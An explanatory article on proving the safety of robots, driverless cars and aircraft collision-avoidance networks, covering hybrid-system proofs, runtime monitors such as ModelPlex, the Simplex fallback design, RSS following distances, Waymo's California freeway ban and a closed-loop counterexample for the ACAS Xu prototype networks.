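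Other theorems handle errors in measurement. If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 10 cm, the safe distance grows by 10 cm. If its speed reading can be wrong, the controller uses the highest speed consistent with the reading. In each case, the engineer must supply a limit on the error. Mitsch and colleagues point out that if this limit comes from a statistical estimate, the result is only a probability of safety.

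Large safe distances can make a robot impractically slow. Mitsch and colleagues calculated speeds for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 seconds. In a doorway that leaves 0.25 m between the robot and the nearest obstacle, it can drive at 0.61 m/s if all obstacles are stationary. If they might move at 1 m/s, the limit falls to 0.12 m/s. For another robot that reacts within 0.1 seconds, with obstacles that might move at 2 m/s, the limit in the doorway is zero.

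Part of this caution comes from the model's assumption that a robot accelerates as hard as it can whenever it is not braking. A refined theorem uses the acceleration the robot actually chooses. The robot in the table may then continue at a steady 2 m/s when a moving obstacle is more than 2.3 m away, whereas the simpler rule makes it brake fully at any distance up to 2.4575 m.

Platzer illustrates why the model must fit the machine with a verified model of a bouncing ball, stored in a file called bouncing-ball.kyx. Renaming the file car.kyx and proving the theorem again would not make any car safer. The model is inaccurate even for balls, because it assumes they lose no energy when they bounce. Runtime monitors test the model's fit while the machine operates.

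### Who is to blame for a collision

A robot that avoids all stationary obstacles never collides in a world where nothing else moves. Once other things can move, "safe" needs a more careful definition, because a robot parked in a corner may be unable to escape a vehicle that drives into it.

Maček, Vasquez and colleagues argue in *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* that nobody can guarantee absolute safety in such surroundings. To guarantee it, the robot would have to avoid every *inevitable collision state*, a state from which it will eventually collide whatever it does. To recognise these states with certainty, it would need to know its entire surroundings and their whole future, but its sensors have limited range and its predictions extend only a short time ahead. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) reach the same conclusion in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile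 Robots with Limited Field-of-Views* for robots that see only part of an unknown, changing environment.

Researchers therefore prove weaker properties, which divide responsibility between the robot and everyone else. Mitsch and colleagues verified four:

| Property | What the robot ensures | What the theorem assumes about obstacles | Collisions that do not count against the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
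| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | They never move | None |
| Passive safety | It touches nothing while it is moving | A top speed | An obstacle hits the robot when it has stopped |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | A top speed, a minimum braking rate and a maximum reaction time | An obstacle that could have stopped hits the stationary robot |
| Passive orientation safety | It avoids the obstacles it can see and can stop within its field of view | A top speed, and that unseen obstacles keep out of its way | An obstacle hits the stationary robot, or one that it could not see when it chose its curve hits it while it is moving |

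Passive safety requires little of others, but it allows the robot to stop in dangerous places. Maček and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives onto a railway track. The robot has time to stop before a train hits it, so its decision is passively safe, even though the train may be unable to avoid the collision. In the earlier paper *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer ask how much a robot must know about other vehicles' goals and limits so that it is not at fault in a collision.

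Passive friendly safety prevents the railway accident by adding the other party's stopping distance to the safe distance. If obstacles brake at a rate of at least b₀ and react within τ seconds, the extra term is

V²/(2b₀) + τV

This adds 1 m for obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, brake at 1 m/s² and react within half a second. The robot in the earlier table would then need 3.4575 m. A train that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 200 m for braking alone, so the robot could cross the track only when every train was far away.

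The theorem for this property has two parts. The first is that the moving robot keeps the extra room in every run. The second is that, once the robot has stopped, in at least one run the obstacle brakes to a halt without touching it. The obstacle can therefore avoid the collision, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. The second part also uses a more realistic obstacle, which takes time to brake and does not swerve. If the obstacle could stop instantly, it would avoid the robot trivially, and the theorem would have little bearing on real vehicles.

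Passive orientation safety suits a robot on a road, where stopping for every vehicle close behind would be useless or even dangerous. The robot is responsible only for what it can see, but it must not drive blindly out of its field of view. On a curve of radius r, a robot whose field of view spans γ radians leaves the visible region after driving a distance of γr. The theorem requires this distance to exceed the safe distance for stationary obstacles. With a 90-degree field of view, the robot in the table can therefore take a curve at 2 m/s only if the radius is more than about 0.83 m.

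This property allows some accidents that most people would blame on the robot. In practice, an obstacle counts as visible if the sensors report it. In Kiekbusch's simulation, RAVON drove into an overhanging obstacle that its remaining scanner may have been unable to detect. Such a collision could satisfy passive orientation safety, since the obstacle was "invisible" when the robot chose its curve, but it would violate passive safety. The choice of property can therefore matter as much as the proof, and it is partly a decision about who should bear the risk.

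A robot that never moves could satisfy all four properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved some liveness properties. One theorem shows that a robot on a clear, straight path can stop inside a target region if the region is large enough for its approach speed and brakes. Another shows that it can cross an intersection when one other vehicle is present, but only if that vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, since otherwise it could block the way forever. Safety from moving obstacles depends instead on an upper limit to their speed.

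### Why no algorithm can settle every case

Mitsch and colleagues had to find their invariants. No algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time and for every hybrid system, whether the system can enter a bad state. Computer scientists call this the *reachability problem* and describe it as *undecidable* in general.

*What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) located part of the boundary between solvable and unsolvable cases. A hybrid automaton is a diagram of modes, such as "accelerating" and "braking", with rules for continuous change within each mode and for switching between modes. The paper gives an algorithm for *initialised rectangular automata*, in which every variable changes at a rate within a fixed interval in each mode. For example, the water level in a tank might fall by 2 to 4 cm per second with a valve in one position and rise by 1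 to 3 cm per second with it in the other. Whenever a variable's interval changes, the variable must be given a new value. These automata also cannot compare variables that change at different rates.

Even the simple braking robot breaks these rules. Its position changes at a rate that depends on its speed, and its speed does not jump to a new value when the robot switches from accelerating to braking.

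Small extensions of the solvable class can make the problem undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues proved this for an automaton with ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can pause. They showed that such an automaton can simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple computer that stores two whole numbers of unlimited size. In one version of the construction, a clock's value represents the number in a counter, and adding one to the counter halves the clock's value, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 might be stored as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a second. Since the value can be halved any number of times, one clock can store arbitrarily large numbers.

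A two-counter machine can carry out any computation, given enough time, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a computation will halt. If "the computation halts" is the bad state, an algorithm for reachability would determine this, so no such algorithm exists. No physical clock has the unlimited precision that this construction uses, so the result is about exact mathematical models, but engineers carry out their proofs on these models.

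Limiting the time makes the problem decidable only in some cases. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that an algorithm can decide whether a rectangular automaton without the jump rule can reach a bad state within a fixed period, provided that no variable ever decreases. If variables can both increase and decrease, the problem is still undecidable.

### Proving particular systems safe

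Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular robot is safe. In *Hybrid Automata*, Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues acknowledged that reachability is undecidable even for very restricted classes of hybrid systems, but gave two procedures for verifying safety. Such procedures give a correct answer if they finish, but they run forever on some systems.

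Another way is to use an invariant, which may take insight to find but is much more mechanical to check. Platzer reports that an algorithm can determine whether a differential equation preserves a given condition, as long as the condition uses only ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, as the braking condition d > s²/(2b) does. But some systems may need more complicated invariants, and the calculations can become too large. In the worst case, the time for the arithmetic grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially.

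A third approach is to overestimate the reachable set by calculating a set that contains every state the system can enter and perhaps some it cannot. If this overestimate contains no bad state, the system cannot enter one. If it does contain a bad state, the danger may be real or may come from the approximation. The square around the curving robot is an overestimate of where the robot could be, and it made the proof easier but added some unnecessary caution.

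A tighter overestimate can remove a false alarm, as the robot on the dry floor of the first example shows. It starts to brake 1 m from the wall, at 2 m/s, and stops half a second later. A crude calculation uses only the fact that its speed stays between 0 and 2 m/s during that time. The robot could then travel as far as 1 m, so the calculation cannot rule out contact with the wall. Suppose the half second is instead split into two equal parts. In the first part, the speed is between 1 and 2 m/s, so the robot travels at most 0.5 m. In the second part, the speed is between 0 and 1 m/s, which adds at most 0.25 m. The total of 0.75 m is still more than the true stopping distance of 0.5 m, but it is small enough to prove that the robot misses the wall.

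## Monitors that test whether the proof still applies

The ground robot's theorem covers every run of a hybrid program, but a real robot may not behave like the program. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that the proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off". They add that any model deviates from the real world, so nobody can establish before deployment that the robot will always fit its model. But the robot can use its own measurements to test whether its behaviour so far fits the model.

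A program that makes such tests during operation is a *runtime monitor*. When a test fails, the monitor hands control to a *fallback controller*, a simple controller that engineers trust to be safe. ModelPlex derives the monitor from the proved model and produces a second proof that the monitor checks the right condition.

### From a theorem to a line of arithmetic

Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank that must never overflow. They describe the tank in differential dynamic logic, the language of the ground robot's proof, as a hybrid program α that repeats two steps. First, the controller chooses a flow f, which is positive when the tank fills and negative when it drains. The flow must be between −1 and (m − x)/ε, where x is the water level, m is the maximum level, and ε is the longest possible time in seconds between decisions. The level then changes at the rate f, without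 ever falling below zero, while a clock t measures the time since the decision. A permitted inflow cannot raise the level above m before the next decision. The theorem is that the level always stays between 0 and m.

A useful monitor has to detect that the system is departing from the model while the system is still safe. A monitor that checked the requirement itself, x ≤ m, would raise the alarm only after the tank had overflowed. A late alarm is often acceptable in ordinary software, because a program can stop and report an error. But with physical machines, as Mitsch and Platzer (2018) note in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else".

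ModelPlex constructs one like this:

1. It considers two successive measurements, with x for the earlier level and x⁺ for the later one.
2. It asks whether at least one run of the model leads from the earlier measurement to the later one. The formula for this is ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺). Angle brackets mean "after some run", whereas the square brackets in a safety theorem mean "after every run".
3. It simplifies the formula before the system goes into operation. The original contains a loop, an open choice and a differential equation, which would take too long to work through between two control decisions. A theorem prover reduces the loop to one cycle, replaces the differential equation with its solution and fills in the open choice with the flow that the controller actually chose.
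4. It proves that the simplified formula implies the original, so any pair of measurements that passes the check fits the model.

For the tank, this leaves three lines of arithmetic:

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The first line tests the controller's choice, the second tests whether the water rose or fell as expected, and the third tests whether the controller ran on time and the water level never went negative. An engineer could write these lines by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out some mistakes that are easy to make, such as checking for a negative level only at the end of the cycle.

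Suppose the maximum level is 1, the controller runs every 2 seconds and the level is now 0.5. The largest permitted inflow is (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The controller chooses 0.2, which passes. Two seconds later, the level should be 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.9, and a reading of 0.9 passes too. If a faulty valve has let in an extra 0.05 per second, the reading is 1.0, so the second line fails and the fallback starts to drain the tank just before it overflows. A practical monitor must also allow some slack around the expected level, because real water does not follow the simplified equation exactly.

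### Three checks at different moments

ModelPlex divides this work among three monitors.

The *controller monitor* runs after the controller chooses an action and before the action reaches the valves or motors. It checks whether the proved model permits that action in the current state. If not, it substitutes the fallback's action. The controller can therefore be an unverified program or a trained network.

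The *model monitor* runs at the start of each cycle and compares the latest measurement with the previous one. It can reveal a stuck valve, a computer that is running late or an environment that the model does not describe. Frequent alarms suggest that the model needs revision.

A deviation may already have done harm by the time the model monitor detects it. If the tank's controller had chosen the full permitted inflow of 0.25, the faulty valve would have raised the level to 1.1, and the alarm would have come after the overflow. The *prediction monitor* guards against this by predicting one cycle ahead. An engineer supplies a limit on how far the real system may deviate from the model, and the monitor accepts an action only if every deviation within that limit leaves the system safe until the next check. With a limit of 0.05 per second, the largest acceptable inflow falls from 0.25 to 0.2.

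Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank with the first two monitors. At 4 seconds the controller requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor rejected the request and drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds an unexpected inflow of 0.05 per second occurred, although the controller's command was acceptable. The model monitor detected the extra inflow at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe. The controller monitor could not have detected it, because it checks only commands.

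They also generated monitors for models from earlier research, including one of the ground robot. The table gives the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each monitor, for an older theorem prover and for KeYmaera X.

| System | Controller monitor, older prover | Controller monitor, KeYmaera X | Model monitor, older prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 84 | 78 | 1,111 |
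| Ground robot | 121 | 108 | not reported |
| Speed limit control for cars | 2,452 | 163 | 19,850 |
| European train control | 153 | not reported | not reported |

Even the largest of these formulas is a small calculation for a modern processor. Generating them was harder: KeYmaera X produced its monitors without human help, but at the time it could not handle every kind of differential equation. The only prediction monitor in the evaluation was for the water tank. The case studies show that the method can produce compact monitors for realistic models, but they do not measure how often those monitors would raise an alarm on a real car or train, or whether the fallback would then succeed.

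### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

The fallback arrangement comes from an older design, the *Simplex architecture*, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex one that nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A simple check then shows whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct however faulty the fast program is.

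Steering commands are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to accept any command that leaves the machine in a state the simple controller can handle. He gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is complex and optimises flight over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and had been using for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable.

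To turn this idea into a switching condition, let G be a set of safe states from which the fallback can keep the system inside G indefinitely. Researchers call such a set a *recoverable region*. At each check, the monitor considers every state the system could enter before the next check if the untrusted command took effect. If all of them are safe and the system is certain to be in G at the next check, the command goes through. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

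The safety argument is by induction. The system starts in G. An accepted command leaves it in G at the next check, and after a rejected command the fallback keeps it there. The system therefore never enters an unsafe state. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the system is still in G, because the fallback's guarantee holds only there.

For a robot approaching a wall, the fallback is full braking, and G is the set of states where the distance to the wall exceeds the stopping distance, d > s²/(2b). The switching condition is then the safe distance from the ground robot's proof for stationary obstacles. The example robot, which checks every 0.1 seconds, needs 1.3075 m of clearance at 2 m/s. If it checked every 0.5 seconds, it would need 2.6875 m.

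Finding G is usually the difficult part. Yang, Islam and colleagues use *barrier certificates*, which are functions used to prove that a system cannot cross from one set of states into another. For the braking robot, one such function is B = s² − 2bd, which is negative throughout G and does not change while the robot brakes, so the robot stays in G until it stops. Realistic machines need much more complicated functions, and a computer may find one that covers only part of the true recoverable region. The system is still safe in that case, but the fallback takes over more often than necessary.

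Sha lists the conditions that the design relies on: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and the simple controller must run on time and work correctly despite any fault the designers assumed possible. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) find that existing methods for designing the backup set no real-time deadline for correcting a potentially unsafe course.

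In its basic form, Simplex protects against a bad controller but assumes that the physical system matches its model. ModelPlex also checks that assumption.

### When the alarm comes too late

A correct alarm may not prevent a collision, as the robot from the first example shows. Its safety argument assumes a dry floor on which it can brake at 4 m/s², and it starts to brake 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s. The floor is wet and allows only 1 m/s². The controller monitor accepts the braking command because it is the one the proof requires. A tenth of a second later, the model predicts a speed of 1.6 m/s but the measured speed is 1.9 m/s, so the model monitor raises the alarm. The robot is now about 0.8 m from the wall and needs 1.8 m to stop. Its fallback is to brake as hard as it can, but it is already doing so and will still hit the wall.

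The 2018 paper contains two theorems that explain the difference between this failure and a bad command. If the controller proposes an unsafe action, the fallback can always replace it before it has any physical effect. If the physical system departs from the model, the theorem for this case guarantees recovery only when the fallback acts from the state in which the departure began. A monitor detects the departure one measurement later, when the system has already left that state.

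The robot needs a model that allows for wet floors before it gets close to the wall. A prediction monitor that assumes braking of at least 1 m/s² would make the robot start braking at least 2 m from the wall. The proof then depends on that lower figure, so it still doesn't cover a robot that drives onto ice.

Monitors also have no data from the time between measurements. A tank could overflow and drain back to the expected level before the next reading, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Mitsch and Platzer exclude this by assuming a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. They acknowledge that no controller can guarantee safety without such a limit. Without one, the monitor can still detect deviations when it takes measurements, but the fallback may not keep the system safe.

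### Measurements that are slightly wrong

If a sensor has any error at all, the tank's condition x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ will almost always fail. Mitsch and Platzer therefore extend the model to include a sensor that may be wrong by up to u, pipes that may deliver up to d times the commanded flow, and a clock that may run slow by a fraction c. The largest permitted inflow becomes

(m − x_s − u)(1 − c)/(dε)

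where x_s is the measured level. If the sensor reads 0.5 but may be wrong by 0.05, the pipes may deliver 10% too much and the clock may lose 2%, the limit falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. The monitor then asks whether some true level, flow and clock speed within these tolerances could explain the measurements.

The 2018 paper develops this approach for *partially observable* systems, in which a monitor cannot measure every quantity the model depends on. Its general pattern for imperfect actuators allows the effect of a command to differ from the command by up to a fixed amount, as when a wheel slips. The monitor has to infer such hidden quantities from changes in the measurable ones.

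Wide tolerances reduce false alarms but let real faults pass. Some faults don't affect the comparison at all. Suppose the tank's level sensor always reads 0.2 too low. Both readings in each pair are wrong by the same amount, so the measured change still matches the model. But the controller operates as if the tank has 0.2 more room than it does, and it can raise the true level to 1.2 without causing an alarm.

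A monitor's checks can also pass when a robot's scanner misses an overhanging obstacle, because the robot's speed and location change as the model predicts and every obstacle it has detected is far enough away. The assumption that sensor errors stay within a limit, or that sensors detect all obstacles, needs evidence from outside the monitor, such as a second sensor of a different kind or tests against known objects.

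The fallback also relies on assumptions about the environment. Draining a tank works only if the outlet opens, and emergency braking works only if the brakes do. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses some of these cases with a fallback controller that tolerates certain physical failures as well as software ones. The design also monitors uncertainty in the system and can use it to trigger the switch to the fallback before the machine reaches the edge of its recoverable region. It covers a particular class of failures, so an engineer still has to argue that failures in practice belong to that class.

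### What driverless cars assume of other drivers

In road traffic, many of the environment assumptions are about people. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye proposed a set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) to make those assumptions explicit. The rules require a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front, not to cut in recklessly, to yield where another driver wrongly takes the right of way, to take care where its view is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever it can without causing another.

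The rule for following another car has a precise formula. The car behind drives at speed v and the car in front at speed w. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate B. The rear car continues to accelerate at a rate a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. It avoids a collision if the initial gap is greater than the difference between the two stopping distances:

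d > vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

In 2023, Megan Strauss and Stefan Mitsch used KeYmaera X to prove that cars that obey the RSS rule for driving one behind another do not collide. Like the ground robot's theorem, this is a closed-loop guarantee.

The required distance depends heavily on what the front car might do. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car responds within half a second, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes at 4 m/s².

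| Behaviour of the front car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| It brakes at up to 4 m/s² | 23 m |
| It brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 79 m |
| It hits a stationary lorry and stops at once | 135 m |

If the engineers assume that the front car never slows at more than 8 m/s², a front car that crashes into a lorry breaks the assumption, and a rear car that kept the required 79 m may hit the front car. A monitor could detect that the front car had slowed too quickly, but the gap would already be too short. The engineers could require 135 m instead, but on a busy motorway other drivers would keep moving into the gap.

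RSS also divides responsibility, as passive safety does for ground robots. A car that brakes correctly may still be hit from behind by a driver following too closely, whom RSS holds responsible. No collisions would occur if every road user obeyed the rules and the stated limits held. Because real drivers may break the rules, RSS guarantees only that the automated car will not cause a collision.

The formula also applies only to road users that the car has detected, and it doesn't cover some dangerous driving. For example, a car in an empty lane satisfies it at any speed, even if a road crew has closed the lane.

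### Waymo and the construction closure

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three driverless Waymo taxis entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, 2026. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. Waymo offers driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas of the United States, and its cars had also used freeways in five of them.

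On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. According to Potter, Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and its June recall report described more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones. Waymo resumed the service later in the year, but the department concluded that Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem.

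Waymo emphasised that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer injury crashes. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reduction was 95%.

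Independent evidence supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The data came from four cities between 2021 and 2024. In Austin, one of those cities, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

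These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on the roads where they mostly drive, but weak evidence about freeway construction zones. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company does not yet have enough freeway miles for a separate one. It also has too few miles to compare deaths alone. The incursions on Route 101 caused no crash, so they would not have raised a crash rate even if the comparison had included freeways.

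### Proof, statistics and restrictions

Crash statistics and closed-loop proofs have different weaknesses. A proof covers rare combinations of events as well as common ones, but only if its model allows for them. Crash statistics need no list of assumptions about the environment, because they come from real cars, with their sensor errors and software faults, in traffic that no model fully describes. But they average over the conditions in which the cars drove, which can hide a serious weakness in rare conditions.

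Rare conditions also take a long time to measure. If a fleet drives a million miles on a certain kind of road without a particular accident, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about three per million miles. New software or a new type of road weakens the evidence further, because the earlier miles may no longer be representative. Waymo treats its crash figures as a check after deployment. To decide whether a new software version is ready, it uses a *safety case*, a structured argument, based on test results and other evidence, that no unreasonable risk remains.

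California's order takes a third approach by restricting where the system may operate. Engineers call the permitted conditions the system's *operational design domain*. A restriction can make an assumption about the environment true without improving the car. If a proof or safety case assumes that no vehicle ahead is travelling at freeway speed, keeping the car off freeways helps satisfy that assumption. The warehouse operator who allows a robot only on dry floors does the same thing.

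The restriction works only if the machine can detect when it is about to leave its domain. A freeway ban is easy to enforce because freeways are marked on the car's map. A rule against entering construction closures is much harder to enforce, because a road crew can set one up overnight on any street. The car has to recognise the cones and signs before it can obey the rule, and three cars failed to keep out on Route 101. The department wants proof that Waymo's system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before lifting the ban.

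## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that passed its tests and still collided

ModelPlex treats a trained network as an untrusted component and checks its commands while the machine runs. Many researchers have instead tried to prove properties of a network before anyone uses it. One of the most popular test cases is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft when and how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Researchers proved several properties of the prototype's networks in 2017, but five years later a search of the closed loop found that the networks could steer an aircraft into a collision even with perfect sensors.

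### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. ACAS X is a newer family of systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for drones. ACAS Xu's designers calculated the best advice in advance for a very large number of situations and stored it in a lookup table. The system can give five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

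According to Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, the table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate it, which cut the memory to less than 3 MB. Seven quantities describe a situation:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction in which the intruder lies
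- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory.

The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen values for the time and the five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through 300 artificial neurons in six layers and gives every advisory a score. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

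These networks are a research prototype. The standards group RTCA SC-147 developed a version of ACAS Xu that uses the large table. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the networks as an alternative design. A fault in the networks is therefore not evidence of the same fault in the standard system.

### Proving a property of one decision

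One well-known property is that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks to which it applies, in about eight hours of computing.

Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either "on" and passes z along, or "off" and outputs zero. If every neuron's mode is fixed, the network reduces to linear formulas, and standard algorithms can determine whether any permitted input violates the property. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, too many to check one by one.

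A tiny network shows how a verifier can avoid most of them. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its two neurons calculate max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and its output is their sum. The property is that the output never exceeds 1. Neither neuron can output more than 1, but this only limits the sum to 2, so the verifier splits the problem on the first neuron:

- If the first neuron is on, x is at least 0. The second neuron must then output 0, so the network outputs x, which is at most 1.
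- If the first neuron is off, x is at most 0. The network then outputs −x, which is also at most 1.

This proves the property for infinitely many inputs, and a single split settled both neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons in the ACAS Xu networks often settled all the others. Their algorithm searches for an input that violates the property. It lets neurons break the max(0, z) rule temporarily, corrects them one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after correcting it repeatedly. If the search rules out every case, the property holds.

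The verifier ran out of time on a property that forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Thirty-five networks violated another property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

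These tools have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark. The benchmark has 186 property-network pairs, and a verifier has 116 seconds for each, whereas some of the original attempts took days. Another benchmark concerns small changes to the images given to a classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

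Rounding errors still complicate verification, because many verifiers model networks using exact numbers while computers run them with rounded ones. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits, as long as they stayed within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly.

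### Why the property does not cover a sequence of turns

The property about an intruder ahead is a network-level guarantee, so it does not cover what happens after the drone turns. Suppose the networks alternated every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. They would satisfy the property because they would never advise "clear of conflict", but the drone's heading would never change by more than 1.5 degrees, and it would fly almost straight at the intruder.

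Whether a turn avoids a collision depends on the advisories that follow, and each advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next one.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point about trained controllers in general. It distinguishes step-wise verification, which checks single decisions, from multi-step verification, which checks the closed loop. A controller can pass step-wise checks everywhere and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. Step-wise tools are much more mature, and the survey's main table lists only three multi-step methods.

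Researchers had tried multi-step verification on collision avoidance before 2022, but only in limited settings. Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables*, calculated reachable sets for selected encounters. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved safety for two simplified systems of their own, partly because some of the real systems were not public.

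### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove a closed-loop guarantee for the prototype over its whole operating range. The drone could fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s (110 to 1,317 km/h) and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active. They defined a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 ft apart horizontally with no vertical separation, which aviation authorities call a near mid-air collision.

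Their environment model was deliberately favourable:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The drone follows every advisory exactly and at once, and "clear of conflict" means that it does not turn.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.

Real encounters are harder, so a proof under these assumptions would have been only a first step towards showing that the system is safe. A collision under the same assumptions is stronger evidence that it is unsafe, because a faulty sensor, a slow response or a swerving intruder cannot have caused it.

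Bak and Tran made the problem manageable by rounding the state of the two aircraft before passing it to the networks. In the first attempt, they divided positions into steps of 500 ft, speeds into steps of 100 ft/s and headings into steps of 1.5 degrees. All the states in one cell of this grid produce the same input, so running a network once gives its advisory for the whole cell. The method works for a network of any size or design because the verifier does not need to analyse its neurons. But the number of cells multiplies with every additional input, so the method suits only controllers with few inputs.

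The search starts from collisions and works back in time:

1. It divides all possible collision states into cells. With the five possible previous advisories, and with the aircraft either level or changing their relative altitude, this gives 1,267,200 starting points.
2. For each one, it calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the turn the drone was making.
3. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states and keeps only the states in which they would really have advised that turn.
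4. It repeats the calculation from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If some lie more than 60,760 ft apart, the search has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.

Working backwards saves effort because the search follows only paths that end in a collision. It can discard many of these early, as soon as it finds that the networks would have given different advice.

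The rounding itself might cause a collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran therefore took a starting point from each path they found and ran the original networks from that point without rounding. If no collision occurred, they refined the grid and searched again. They proved that this process eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one.

### How the networks caused collisions

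With the coarse grid, the search usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks produced collisions from the same starting points.

In the most worrying case, the drone is flying at 114 ft/s (125 km/h) and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s (1,207 km/h). The drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path, and from the starting state that Bak and Tran give, the aircraft would pass about 4,300 ft apart if neither turned. But when the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the system advises a weak right turn, and it keeps advising right turns until the drone is back in the intruder's path. After 61 seconds, the aircraft are 254 ft apart. The property about an intruder directly ahead does not apply to this encounter because the intruder is never ahead.

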